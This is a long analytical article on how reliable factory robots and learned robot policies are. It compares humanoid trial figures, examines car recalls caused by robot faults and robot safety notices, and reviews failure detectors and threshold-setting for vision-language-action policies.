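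Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, described the March trial differently. He said two robots installed nuts and moved materials for three hours and completed about 90% of their assigned work, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test*. A robot that makes no mistakes but works too slowly could also complete 90% of its assigned work. The two statements may well describe the same failures, but their definitions of success differ.

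The duration of the July test is missing too. Christa points out in *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* that Xiaomi has not explained how many cycles it counted, what it treated as an error, or whether it included rework and human help. If the July test also lasted three hours, or about 142 cycles, the robot failed about three times, compared with 14 times in March, which is a clear improvement. But a human worker at 99% would fail once or twice in the same period, and that difference is too small to separate the robot's performance from the human's with any confidence. TechNode's translation also calls the human figure a "qualification rate", which usually means the share of pieces that pass inspection, so it may leave out slow cycles and dropped nuts.

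Xiaomi's robots have a 90% success rate on two newer tasks, sorting flexible side panels for the centre console and folding boxes. In EqualOcean's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robots Begin Internships in Car Factories*, Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, calls for a factory robot to succeed 10,000 times out of 10,000. A robot with a 98% success rate would fail 200 of those times. Xiaomi's robots are still prototypes under internal testing, according to eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* (2026).

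UBTech, a humanoid robot maker in Shenzhen, estimates that its Walker S2 is 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control. Michael Tam, the company's chief brand officer, gave these figures in an interview that appears in The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026), but he didn't name a factory or describe a test. Still, companies seldom exaggerate their own weaknesses, so the estimate is more believable than an equally precise claim of high productivity would be.

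Robots can make up for low speed by working longer hours. The Walker S2 changes its own batteries and can run almost continuously, according to MERICS, a German research institute on China. At 50% of human productivity, it needs 16 hours to do the work of a person's eight-hour shift. At 30%, it couldn't finish that work even in 24 hours. It also needs a person to change its hands when it switches tasks, and a success rate for a single task wouldn't include this intervention.

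### The published results side by side

The table compares the main humanoid deployments. "ND" marks items that the companies did not disclose in the accounts discussed above.

| Robot and site | Task | Duration and volume | Speed | Success rate | Human help | Barrier | Source of figures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW Spartanburg | Loading sheet metal | 1,250 hours, about 30,000 cycles | ND (target: 84 seconds) | ND (target: over 99%) | ND (target: zero) | ND | Robot maker | Ended in 2025 |
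| AEON, BMW Leipzig | Battery modules, exterior parts | Production tasks since June 2026 | ND | ND | ND | ND | None yet | Pilot |
| Digit, Schaeffler Cheraw | Carrying baskets | Since early 2025, eight hours a day | About one basket a minute | ND | A contractor watches; interventions ND | Plexiglass enclosure | Newspaper report, customer | In use when the newspaper visited |
| Digit, GXO Flowery Branch | Moving totes | Over 100,000 totes | ND | ND | ND | ND | Robot maker, customer | Continues |
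| HMND 01, Siemens Erlangen | Moving totes | Two weeks; total moves ND | 60 an hour | Above 90% | ND | ND | Robot maker, customer | Trial finished |
| G2, Longcheer, June 2026 | Loading tablets into testers | Six days, over 17,000 tablets | About 260 an hour for the line | 99.99% | At least one intervention | ND; works alongside people | Robot maker, public livestream | In use in July 2026 |
| Xiaomi humanoid, own car plant | Loading nuts | Three hours in March; July ND | 76-second takt time in March | 90.2%, then 98% | ND | ND | Xiaomi | Prototype tests |
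| Walker S2, sites ND | Stacking boxes, quality control | ND | 30–50% of a person's productivity | ND | A person changes its hands | ND | Robot maker | Varies by customer |

The entry on people working alongside the G2 is based on AGIBOT's account, as reported in Robotics 24/7's *AGIBOT rolls off 15,000th robot from production line*. It does not show whether there was a barrier, because a robot can share a line with people and still have a guard around its arms.

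The robots in service longest have no published success rate, and the published rates for the other robots, except the G2, come only from short trials. The table has no full count of interventions for any robot. Marco Wang, an independent researcher at the market research firm Interact Analysis, said in January 2026 that many deployments were still proofs of concept or demonstrations. Digit and the G2 have since become the best counterexamples, but both do simple handling work, and no outside body has published a measurement of either robot's reliability.

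### Why the figures cannot be ranked

A success rate depends on what the company counts, so the ranking in the success column (AGIBOT first, Xiaomi second and Humanoid third) may not show which robots are most reliable. Suppose a robot loads three sheet-metal parts per cycle and places each one correctly 99.67% of the time. It then gets all three right in 99% of cycles. A ten-hour shift has room for 428 cycles of 84 seconds, and the robot has about a 1.4% chance of completing them all without an error. The maker could truthfully report a success rate of 99.7% for placements, 99% for cycles or 1.4% for shifts.

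The companies in the table count different things. Figure's target was for cycles with all three parts in place, Humanoid counted picks and placements, and AGIBOT seems to have counted tablets. The Shanghai government's article credits AGIBOT's robots with a 100% success rate at telling good tablets from bad ones. But the test equipment checks the tablets, so a robot could sort every one correctly and still drop a few. AGIBOT also advertises a positioning accuracy of 0.1 millimetres at a car-battery plant, which measures how closely an arm can reach a point but not how often the robot completes the job.

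Retries can change a figure just as much. If a robot grasps 80% of totes on the first try and 80% of the rest on the second, its success rate is 80% per grasp and 96% per tote. Anyone comparing two robots needs to know whether both makers counted the same way, but makers rarely explain how they counted.

Human help is harder to detect from outside. A remote operator can correct a grasp, and on film the cycle will look the same as an autonomous one. A worker can straighten a part while the robot keeps moving, which wouldn't count as an intervention under Figure's definition. There is no evidence that any of the companies in the table concealed remote help, but they haven't published counts that would rule it out. Readers therefore can't tell a robot that succeeds 98% of the time on its own from one that succeeds 90% of the time and has a person correcting most of its failures.

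Large totals have a different weakness, because they leave out failures. Digit could have moved 100,000 totes in 100,100 attempts or in 120,000. A short trial can count every attempt, but the company chooses which hours to publish. The tasks also vary in difficulty. A tote has handles and can be picked up even if the robot is a centimetre off, while the nuts at Xiaomi's station are hard to grip the same way twice. Xiaomi's robot may be more capable than AGIBOT's, even though AGIBOT's has the better figure.

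Reported figures can also become exaggerated as other people repeat them. Humanoid reported more than 30 minutes of continuous autonomous work and, separately, more than eight hours of uptime, which normally means the time a machine is switched on and able to work. A post on Siemens' community site included both figures, but the company's press release in April gave only the eight hours. Four days later, The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026) presented the uptime as a full shift in its headline and as more than eight hours of autonomous tote handling in its text.

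## How do recalls limit the work a robot is trusted with?

A success rate covers only the faults that somebody notices at the time. If a faulty product passes every check and reaches customers, its maker may have to recall it, asking owners to return it for inspection, repair or replacement. One undetected fault can then cast doubt on hundreds of good products. Robot makers also send factories safety notices about hazards in robots they have already sold, and a notice can stop a robot that has never spoiled a part.

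Cars provide the best public evidence, because US car makers must explain every safety recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, which publishes their reports. NHTSA (2026) counted 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, covering about 29 million vehicles. The causes below are the car makers' own findings. All the robots involved were programmed robots.

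### Skipped welds and loosened bolts

In July 2018, welding robots at Subaru's plant in Indiana skipped some spot welds around the B-pillar of the Ascent SUV, the post between the front and rear doors. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 18V-508* (2018) attributes this to a programming error. A routine sampling inspection found one car with missing welds on 21 July, five days after the plant built the first suspect car, and the plant corrected the program the next day.

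Subaru used the welding robots' operation records to identify the cars that might be affected. It recalled 293, although it estimated that fewer than 1% of them, at most two cars, had the fault. A car with missing welds could not be repaired, so Subaru undertook to inspect all 293, destroy any that had the fault and replace them with new cars. Press reports that it scrapped all 293 go beyond what Subaru told the regulator.

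Toyota's April 2026 recall involved only four cars in the United States, but the fault had spread from one robot to another at a supplier that welds seat brackets for the RAV4. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V256* (2026), a shim (a thin spacer) on a fixture obstructed and damaged the robot that welded the passenger-side brackets. The robot then missed two of the six welds on some brackets. The robot also damaged the tip dresser, which restores worn welding electrode tips. A second robot, which welded the driver-side brackets, used the same tip dresser, and its worn tips left weak or missing welds at three of the six points.

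Inspectors at another supplier noticed the driver-side brackets first, so the investigation started at the robot further from the cause. Toyota's account gives no sign of an error in either robot's program, so an engineer could have checked both line by line without finding the problem. Toyota also couldn't estimate how many of the four cars had a dangerous seat. The regulator's form requires a whole number for the percentage, so Toyota entered "1" and explained that it meant "unknown".

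Honda's problem took much longer to discover. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-859* (2024) describes a robot at the seat supplier Adient that tightened bolts in driver's seat frames. The controllers for its arm and tightening tool sometimes lost synchronisation, and the robot then loosened bolts that already had the right torque. The first sign of the problem was a customer's warranty claim in July 2023. Adient introduced a torque inspection in January 2024 and changed the software in February. Honda decided on a recall in November 2024, more than 15 months after the first claim. By then it had received five claims and no reports of injuries.

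The recall covered 121 vehicles built over about ten months, and Honda estimated that all of them had the fault. That is an average of one bad seat every two or three days, across eight versions of Honda and Acura cars. A sampling inspection could easily miss a fault this rare. If the robot's tool recorded the torque only when it first tightened a bolt, its records would not have shown the fault either.

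### The checks between a fault and a customer

Before production starts, engineers at car makers and their suppliers normally go through the manufacturing process step by step and list what could go wrong. They rate each possible failure by how severe it would be, how often it is likely to occur and how likely the factory is to detect it. This is called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A missing weld in a B-pillar rates high on severity even if it rarely happens, whereas a scratch on a hidden bracket rates low.

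A control plan puts this analysis into practice. It specifies what to measure, with which tool, on how many units, and what to do when a measurement is outside the limits. Some checks take place at the station and others at end-of-line inspection, when the product is complete but some of its welds and bolts are no longer visible.

FMEA is harder to do for a learned policy because people discover many of its errors, like the snagged cable hooks at Erlangen, only when the robot makes them. A factory can still list the ways a bolt in the finished product can be wrong (missing, loose, crooked or the wrong type) and check for each one, even without knowing which movements would cause it.

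Automated checks can also fail. In April 2026, an internal audit at Tesla's factory in Fremont found a car without its certification label, which includes the weight limits. The automated vision tool meant to confirm the label had been working inconsistently, and some of the suspect cars had been built as far back as 17 months earlier. Tesla recalled 14,575 cars and estimated that 45% of them, or about 6,600, lacked the label, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V315* (2026). Labels are cheap to replace, but a tool that missed bad welds for 17 months would have caused a far worse problem.

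An inspection can also measure the wrong thing. Jalopnik's *Nissan Spent 2 Days Installing Altima Airbags With The Wrong Bolts* (2026) reports that Nissan recalled 149 cars after a worker fitted bolts meant for a pickup truck. The tightening data showed nothing unusual because every wrong bolt was tightened to the correct torque. Nissan found the explanation in its material handling records and production video, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V526*.

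Once a factory finds a bad part, it must quarantine every suspect unit until somebody has cleared, repaired or destroyed it. Honda had to recall another 32 vehicles because of the same seat bolts, after some faulty seat frames that Adient had reported as scrapped went into new cars by mistake. Honda began investigating in June 2025, when it learned of a faulty car outside the first recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V054* (2026). One of the 32 left the assembly line 11 days after the supplier introduced its torque inspection, so the new check did not stop that frame.

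Quarantine can continue after products leave the factory. *EXPANSION-Stop Sale/Safety Recall* (Blank, 2026) told Honda's dealers to stop selling 26 of these vehicles (the other six were Acuras). The cars were two or three model years old by then, so most presumably already had owners.

The last of these controls is approval of the production process. In the car industry, a supplier usually has to complete a production part approval process, or PPAP, before it ships a new part. The supplier gives the customer its FMEA, its control plan and measurements from a trial run, typically of at least 300 consecutive parts made with production tools at production speed. If the supplier later changes the tools, materials or method, it must tell the customer, who can ask for a new approval. This system can miss small changes, such as a shim on a welding fixture. Toyota did not report who fitted the shim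 or whether anyone had approved it.

### Why some recalls are so much larger than others

Traceability means being able to connect a finished product with the parts, machines and settings used to make it. Ford relied on it in August 2026, after a fault in the carts that its workers use to repair badly tightened joints. A software update had let the carts record a repair as "Passed" even if nobody had tightened the joint. Ford installed the update at the first plant in February, and workers at a Chicago plant noticed the problem in May.

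By then, carts at seven plants had used the faulty software. Ford checked the records of every vehicle the carts had repaired and confirmed the correct torque for all but 23. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V550* (2026), each of the 23 had only one suspect joint, which might hold anything from a speaker to a seat belt pretensioner. Without those records, Ford might have had to inspect every repaired vehicle.

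Nissan recalled 26,432 vehicles because a supplier had badly welded some door strikers, the loops that hold a car door shut. It estimated that 1% of the recalled vehicles had the fault. Fox Business' *Nissan recalling over 26,000 vehicles due to door issue* reports that an earlier check of about 23,930 cars found possible problems in only 12, or about one in 2,000.

| Recall | Fault | How it came to light | Vehicles recalled | Estimated share with the fault |
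|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subaru, 2018 | Skipped body welds | Sampling inspection | 293 | Under 1% |
| Honda, 2024 | Loosened seat bolts | Warranty claims | 121 | 100% |
| Honda, 2026 | Scrapped seat frames in new cars | Report of one faulty car | 32 | 100% |
| Toyota, 2026 | Missing or weak seat-bracket welds | Inspection at another supplier | 4 in the US | Unknown |
| Tesla, 2026 | Missing labels | Internal audit | 14,575 | 45% |
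| Ford, 2026 | Repairs recorded but not done | Workers making a repair | 23 | 58% |
| Nissan door strikers | Weak welds | Technician fitting a door | 26,432 | 1% |

The last column gives only a rough idea of how precisely a maker could identify its bad products, because the percentages are the makers' own estimates and some faults are more common than others. Ford also recalled 179,698 vehicles in 2026 over loose seat bolts, according to Kelley Blue Book's *ford recalls nearly 180000 vehicles for fault seat frames*, almost 1,500 times as many as in Honda's first recall, which involved a similar bolt. But Ford blamed a wrong torque setting at a supplier, which could have affected many more seats than Honda's occasional loss of synchronisation, so better records probably don't explain the whole difference.

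The number of suspect products can matter more to a robot's economics than the number of bad ones. Suppose it costs $200 to inspect a recalled car. Inspecting 293 cars would then cost $58,600, or about $29,000 for each of the two cars that might be bad, before anyone replaces them. The robot in the earlier break-even example had $220 a shift to spend on failures when it worked three shifts a day. One recall of this size would use up that money for 266 shifts, or about four months of working days. (Whether the car maker, its supplier or the robot's maker pays depends on their contracts and on product liability law.)

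Some owners never respond to a recall. NHTSA puts the average completion rate for vehicle recalls from 2024 at 73.4%, the highest in 11 years.

### When the robot itself has the fault

Universal Robots, a Danish maker of collaborative robot arms, issued three notices between March 2025 and March 2026 about faults in its robots' software. The company found all three faults in internal tests and had no reports of them from the field.

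Universal Robots' most serious recall affected two of its larger arms, the UR20 and UR30. When the safety system detected an apparent internal fault, the robot could stop so harshly that it damaged a joint. Repeated stops could worsen the damage until the joint failed, which could seriously injure or kill anyone within reach, according to the company's *SAFETY NOTICE* (2025). Customers had to install new software that prevented the harsh stops and could detect a joint that was about to fail. If a particular fault message then appeared, they could not use the robot again until the company had repaired it.

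In October 2025, Universal Robots reported that under unusual circumstances the emergency stop could halt the arm without cutting power to its motors, which breaks the rules for that category of stop. The company's *Product Notice* (2025) identifies no risk of injury, because the safety system still monitors the arm and cuts the power if it moves. Customers again had to update their software, and the company withdrew the faulty versions from its website.

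The fault in the March 2026 notice involved network services, which let other computers communicate with the robot. Some kept running even though the robot's screen showed them as disabled, and some accepted remote commands while a person was controlling the robot by hand. People were in danger only if a user had opened network ports that are closed by default, an operator was within reach of the arm, and an outside computer connected and moved it. Universal Robots' *Safety Notice* (2026) rates this as unlikely but warns of serious injury. Customers had to install software version 5.25.1 or later and confirm receipt.

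That last notice may matter more for learned policies than for ordinary programs, because a learned policy often runs on a separate, powerful computer that sends commands to the arm over a network. A factory that uses a learned policy is therefore more likely to have opened the ports.

Owners can find it hard to keep up with the updates. In March 2025 the company told UR20 and UR30 owners to install version 5.21.2 or higher. Those who later chose 5.22 or 5.23 got the emergency-stop error. In the October notice, the company told them to install 5.24 or higher, but 5.24 had the problem with network services. An owner who followed every instruction could have needed three updates in just over a year, because the first two each fixed one fault but left or introduced another.

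Internal tests are not always the first to reveal a fault. Universal Robots' *Safety notice for all UR3, UR5, UR10 CB3 (Generation 3) robots* explains that the company traced a case of unexpected motion in its older arms to an error that followed a fault in an encoder, the sensor that measures a joint's position. A factory therefore needs a record of which software each arm runs, a person who reads the notices, and a plan for making the product while the robot is out of use. Without these, managers may be tempted to keep an unsafe robot running because the line depends on it.

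### One update in twenty robots

No published recall seems to have been traced to a learned policy. That isn't strong evidence that learned policies are safe, because they have done little safety-critical work and no one has checked every filing for their involvement. Tesla's inspection tool may be the closest case, but Tesla did not report whether the tool used a trained model, and it checked labels rather than moving anything.

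A single update can give every robot in a fleet the same learned policy. If the new version has a fault, every robot will have it, whereas a damaged welding arm spoils only its own parts and perhaps a neighbour's. Programmed machines can also share a bad update, as Ford's repair carts did, but an engineer can at least read the changed code.

Suppose 20 stations in several plants receive an update that makes one cycle in 1,000 go wrong without triggering an alert. Each station runs 379 cycles a shift, and inspectors check one unit in 50 well enough to recognise the fault. On average, the stations will produce 50,000 units before an inspector sees a bad one. One station would take 132 shifts to produce that many, but 20 stations together take fewer than seven.

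The shared update therefore does not necessarily lead to a larger recall. A fleet makes bad units 20 times as fast, but its inspectors also find the first one 20 times as fast, so the average number of suspect units is about 50,000 either way. This holds only if all the plants share their results and stop as soon as one of them finds the fault. If the stations are spread evenly over four plants that each wait for their own first case, the average rises to 200,000. Once someone has found the fault, each shift of delay adds 379 suspect units at one station but 7,580 across the fleet. At Ford, 34 days passed between the discovery in Chicago and the first review by the company's group for critical concerns.

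Robotaxis have been recalled for faults in their shared driving software. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles after two incidents, according to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025). Waymo recalled nearly 4,000, its second recall in two months, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*. Waymo could fix its vehicles with new software. A factory can update its robots just as easily, but the update won't repair the seats and doors the robots have already made.

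### Records that can clear a product

A learned policy may give a factory better records than a programmed robot does. The policy needs camera images to work, so the factory can store the images from every cycle along with the robot's movements, the forces on its gripper and the version of the policy. Nissan needed production video to find out why its airbag bolts were wrong. A factory using a learned policy would already have much of this kind of video, if it kept the images and linked them to each product's serial number.

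In the 20-station example, the 50,000 suspect units include about 50 bad ones. If the maker can use its records to clear 99% of the good units, it has to recall only about 550. But if it also wrongly clears one bad unit in ten, about five faulty units will stay with customers.

A record helps limit a recall only if it shows the state of the product. A robot can log that it completed a tightening movement without having tightened anything, and Ford's carts similarly recorded unfinished repairs as "Passed". People also log unfinished work as complete. AutoSpies' *Say What?* describes a team leader at Ford who did this with a repair when a seat bolt was still missing. An independent measurement, such as a torque check with a second tool after the robot has finished, gives much better grounds for leaving a car out of a recall.

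### What an update does to an approved process

Subaru's engineers corrected their welding program within a day and could see which lines they had changed. Engineers usually correct a learned policy with more demonstrations and more training, which change many parameters at once. The new version may stop leaving nuts crooked but start gripping another part differently. Under a strict reading of the car industry's rules, each new version is a change to the process, and the customer may want to approve the process again.

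This conflicts with how companies have improved these robots so far. Not all of the 60 or so fixes at Longcheer's tablet factory changed the learned policy, but if the robots there had been tightening seat bolts, even a dozen new approvals would have slowed the work considerably. A factory can avoid frequent approvals by freezing one version and releasing improvements in occasional batches, but the robot then keeps its known faults for longer.

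The usual trial run of 300 parts is also too short to catch rare faults reliably. A process that spoils one part in 1,000 has a 74% chance of completing it without a bad part, so a new version of the policy could pass and still cause a large recall. Deciding how much to retest after an update is therefore harder than the existing rules suggest. Installing the update at one station first limits the number of suspect products, but in the earlier example the fault would take an average of 132 shifts to appear at that station.

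### The jobs that robots get first

Most published deployments involve work that a factory can easily check or undo. If a robot puts a tote on the wrong conveyor, someone can move it back, and a tablet goes straight into test equipment. At Spartanburg, the humanoid placed the sheet metal, but programmed arms made the welds. Xiaomi's nut station is the closest to the bolts in these recalls, but its robots are still prototypes. None of these companies has named recalls as a reason for its choice of tasks, and moving totes is also easier than fastening seats, so the pattern may have more than one cause.

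A factory that wants to use a learned policy to fasten seat bolts can make the job more like the tote job by measuring every bolt with a separate tool, holding the seat until the result is in, and storing the result under the car's serial number. The measurement catches most failures that would otherwise be silent, and each one then causes a delay of a couple of minutes. With this check, a robot that succeeds 98% of the time could be acceptable for the seat bolt, whereas even 99.99% might not be enough without it.

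## How can a robot tell that it needs a person?

A separate torque tool finds a loose seat bolt no matter why the robot left it loose. Most learned policies come with no such independent check. Suh, Han and colleagues tested two of these policies, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T, in *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026). At each step the policies output seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for turning it and one for opening or closing it. None of these numbers can mean "stop" or "fetch someone". If the camera image goes black, the policy still outputs seven numbers and the robot acts on them.

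The alarm therefore has to come from a failure detector that runs alongside the policy. A detector can miss a failure, or it can raise a false alarm and interrupt a cycle that would have succeeded. It can also raise the alarm too late. The robot can try again while the gripper still holds the part, but not once the part has moved on to the next station.

### Checks on sensors and limits

The simplest detectors use measurements of the task and no information from the policy. An engineer picks a quantity that should stay within a known range, such as a torque, a weight or the time since the cycle began, and the controller stops the robot when the reading leaves that range.

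Several such checks would suit the packaging job at Erlangen. A force sensor in the wrist can weigh whatever the gripper is carrying, so if one bag weighs 200 grams, a reading of 400 means the robot has taken two and should put them back. A light beam just above the product would detect a cable end lying there, because the cable would interrupt it. The distance between the gripper's fingers shows whether they are holding a part, since they close completely when empty. A time limit catches a robot that keeps repeating the same useless push.

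These checks need few resources and react almost at once, and an engineer can say exactly what will trigger each one. But they cover only faults that somebody has anticipated, and learned policies are prone to unexpected ones.

### Black and frozen images

A robot's cameras can also fail. Suh and colleagues simulated blackouts, in which the policy received a black image, and freezes, in which it kept receiving the image from the moment the fault began. They applied each fault to either the camera that viewed the whole scene or the one on the robot's wrist, and ran 450 simulated attempts per condition.

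When the scene camera blacked out, the success rate fell to 29% for π0.5 and 52% for GR00T. When the wrist camera blacked out, it fell to 13% and 12%. Freezes lowered success rates further, to 6–9% with a frozen scene camera and 0–4% with a frozen wrist camera.

The robots also failed differently when a camera froze than when it went black. On one set of tasks, π0.5 moved objects it should have left alone in 43% of runs when the wrist camera was frozen from the start, compared with 5% in a blackout. In 36% of runs with the frozen camera, it produced a contact force above 100 newtons for at least five consecutive steps, which never happened in a blackout. GR00T exceeded a joint's speed limit in 82% of runs with a frozen wrist camera and 3% with a black one. Blackouts of the wrist camera caused more drops if they began after the gripper had closed, although the difference was small for π0.5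 (4% against 2%).

On a real WidowX arm, π0.5 put a block in a bowl in all ten trials with working cameras. It succeeded in nine of ten trials when the scene camera's image was black, though in two of those nine the arm touched something other than the block. It succeeded in five of ten when the scene camera's image was frozen, and in none when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. Ten trials per condition is too few to give precise success rates, but the wrist camera result is unlikely to be due to chance.

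A frozen camera is difficult to detect from the robot's movements at first. In the simulations, the commands stayed almost identical to normal ones for the first second after the wrist camera froze, but by two and a half seconds they pointed in largely unrelated directions. Software that looks for strange images may not detect the freeze either, because a frozen image is an ordinary picture of the workplace. Comparing each image with the previous one is much simpler and should work. Real camera images contain slight random noise, so two identical images in a row almost certainly mean that the camera has frozen. The controller can then stop the robot within the first second of the freeze.

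Suh and colleagues also tried to keep the robot working through the fault. When they replaced the black scene image with an average of normal training images (in the policy's internal format), π0.5's success rate rose from 23% to 65%, but it also disturbed other objects in 13% of runs, up from 7%. A factory would usually do better to stop the robot, because somebody will notice a stopped robot but may not notice a part it has nudged out of place.

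### Scores from inside the policy

Before a VLA outputs a movement, it converts the images and the instruction into long lists of numbers, called features. *SAFE* (2025) introduces a failure detector that uses the features from the VLA's last layer. In simulated tasks, the features of failing runs clustered in one region, even across different tasks. In one example, the features moved into this region only after the robot dropped a pot.

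One version of the detector is a small network, g, that gives the features at each step a value between 0 and 1. The failure score at step t is the sum of the values so far:

s(t) = g(1) + g(2) + … + g(t)

Training pushes this score up for failed runs and down for successful ones. It needs only one label per run, so nobody has to mark when a run went wrong. Because the score is a sum that can only grow, it rises even in a good run, so the alarm threshold has to change during the run.

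*SAFE* compares detectors by the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one. Guessing would give 50% and a perfect detector 100%. In simulation, the two versions of SAFE averaged 81% and 82% on tasks they had trained on, and 78% and 77% on new tasks.

Detectors of unfamiliar input instead measure how far the current images or features are from those of earlier successful runs, and treat a large distance as a warning. The best distance-based detector in the same comparison averaged 81% on known tasks and 74% on new ones. SAFE's advantage was therefore mostly on new tasks, so it matters less in a factory where the robot does the same job all day.

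Unfamiliar things aren't always a problem, though. A new batch of shinier bags might set off the alarm even if the robot can pack them without trouble. The alarm can also fail to go off when something is wrong, because a snagged cable like those at Erlangen looks much like any other cable in a bag.

### Plans that contradict each other

Many policies plan further ahead than they act. For example, a policy might plan 16 steps, carry out eight and then plan again, which gives it two plans for the next eight steps. If the old plan takes the gripper to the left of a box and the new one takes it to the right, the arm may hit the box.

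*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a detector that measures this kind of inconsistency. Because there may be several good ways to do a task, Sentinel compares the whole range of movements that the policy might produce at each planning step. It needs only a set of successful runs, which show how much the plans normally change, and no examples of failure.

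A stalled robot can produce consistent plans that all keep it where it is. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model (VLM), which answers questions about images, to check video of the robot for progress on the task. This check is slower, but a stalled robot is less urgent than one that is swinging about.

Agia reports that Sentinel detected more than 97% of failures in simulated tasks and on a real mobile robot that tucked in a chair. A detection rate is informative only alongside the false alarm rate, because a detector that raised the alarm on every run would catch every failure. *SAFE* compared detectors and found that Sentinel's consistency check scored 83% to 85% with a policy called π0-FAST, but only 47% to 48% with the closely related π0 on the same tasks, which is no better than guessing. That comparison left out Sentinel's video check and came from the developers of a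 rival detector. Even so, a factory should test a consistency check on the exact policy it plans to use.

### A second model as judge

A VLM can also judge the robot's work by itself. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) trained one to compare images from before and after each step of a task. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) trained another to decide whether a recorded run matched its instruction. *FPC-VLA* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses a VLM before the robot acts, to judge whether the gripper should open or close each time it is about to.

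| Judge | When it checks | Test | Failures caught | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacaud and colleagues | After each step | Simulated and real robot images | 76% | 9% |
| Grislain and colleagues | After the run | About 200 simulated runs | 87% | 6% |
| Grislain and colleagues | After the run | 276 recordings of real robots | 79% | 30% |
| Yang and colleagues | Before the gripper moves | 50 real trials for each of five tasks | Measured task success instead | Measured task success instead |

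Grislain and colleagues count a successful run as the "positive" result, so their published recall is the share of successful runs that the judge recognised. The rates in the table follow from their precision and recall. The "failures" in their real recordings were successful runs that the team had paired with the wrong instruction. On these recordings, a general-purpose VLM with no special training gave the correct answer 75% of the time, compared with 74% for the judge.

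Pacaud and colleagues' judge caught 89% of imprecise grasps and pushes but only 61% of cases where the object ended up in the wrong position or state. The most common failure at Erlangen, a cable end lying on the product, belongs to the second group, so this judge would probably be weakest at catching it.

A 9% false alarm rate would also make most alarms false when failures are rare. At the example station, a robot with a 99% success rate completes about 375 good cycles per shift and fails about four times. At these rates, one check per cycle would produce 34 false alarms and catch three of the four failures, so only about one alarm in 13 would be real. Failures were far more common in the team's test data than they would be on a production line.

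The judge takes 4.3 seconds per check on a powerful processor if it writes out its reasoning, and 0.7 seconds if it doesn't. A robot that finishes its work in 70 seconds of a 76-second takt time would have time for one of the longer checks but not two.

False alarms can also do harm when no person is involved. Pacaud and colleagues connected their judge to a UR5 arm that put food in a box, arranged fruit on plates and stacked cups. When the judge reported a failure, the robot could retry up to three times. Without a judge, the arm succeeded in 34 of 60 normal runs and in nine of 60 runs in which a person moved or swapped the objects. With the trained judge, it succeeded in 44 normal runs and 38 disturbed ones. With the same VLM before training, it succeeded in 25 disturbed runs, more than with no judge, but in only 28 normal runs, which was fewer, because the VLM could not tell good work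 from bad reliably enough.

When Yang and colleagues' supervisor rejects a gripper movement, it corrects the movement instead of calling a person. It outputs a direction and a small or large distance, and the software adjusts the movement to match. On a Xiaomi robot that stacked blocks, the supervisor raised successes from 36 to 42 out of 50. On a two-armed ALOHA robot moving a cup, it raised them from 42 to 45. Chance could explain part of these small gains. The check takes about 1.8 seconds, but it runs at most three times per task. The supervisor cannot detect a part that slips after the grasp. Yang and colleagues point out that detecting such a slip usually requires a force or torque sensor.

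### Where to set the alarm

A detector that produces a score needs a threshold, and guessing one would give an unpredictable number of alarms. Conformal prediction is a method for setting the threshold from recorded runs. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

1. Record n successful cycles and note the highest failure score in each.
2. Rank these n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a, the largest acceptable share of good cycles with a false alarm.
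4. Use the score at position k = ceil((n + 1)(1 − a)) as the threshold, where "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. Any higher score raises the alarm.

If the next good cycle resembles the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in a ranking of all n + 1 scores. It causes a false alarm only if it lands in one of the n + 1 − k places above position k, so the chance of a false alarm is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). This is no more than a as long as k is at least (n + 1)(1 − a). The formula rounds that value up to give the lowest position that meets the condition.

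With 99 recorded cycles and a = 5%, k is 95. The next good cycle can rank in any of 100 places, five of which are above the threshold.

At the example station, 5% still means about 19 false alarms per shift. Reducing that to one requires an a of 1/379, or about 0.26%. The formula then works only with at least 378 recorded cycles, because with fewer it gives a position beyond the end of the list. With exactly 378, the threshold is the highest score in any of them. Recording that many takes a full shift, and someone has to confirm that every recorded cycle was good.

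The 5% limit is an average over many possible sets of recordings, so the rate at a factory with one set may be higher or lower. With 99 recorded cycles, the actual false alarm rate will usually be between 2% and 9%, or 8 to 34 false alarms per shift. With 378 cycles and a target of one false alarm per shift, the actual average has about a 14% chance of being more than two per shift.

The more detectors a factory uses, the lower each one's false alarm rate has to be. If a factory runs three detectors and stops the robot when any of them raises the alarm, their false alarm rates can add up. To be sure of no more than one false alarm per shift in total, the factory has to keep each detector below one false alarm every three shifts, which requires at least 1,136 recorded cycles.

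Conformal prediction used in this way limits false alarms but not missed failures. As a rough calculation, suppose a detector scores a failed run above a good one 82% of the time, as SAFE did on known tasks, and that the scores of good and failed runs follow bell curves of equal width. It would catch about 37% of failures at a false alarm rate of 5%, but only about 7% at a rate of 0.26%. High scores may separate failed runs from good ones better in practice than this assumption implies, but a factory that wants very few false alarms will probably miss many failures unless its detector is much better than this one.

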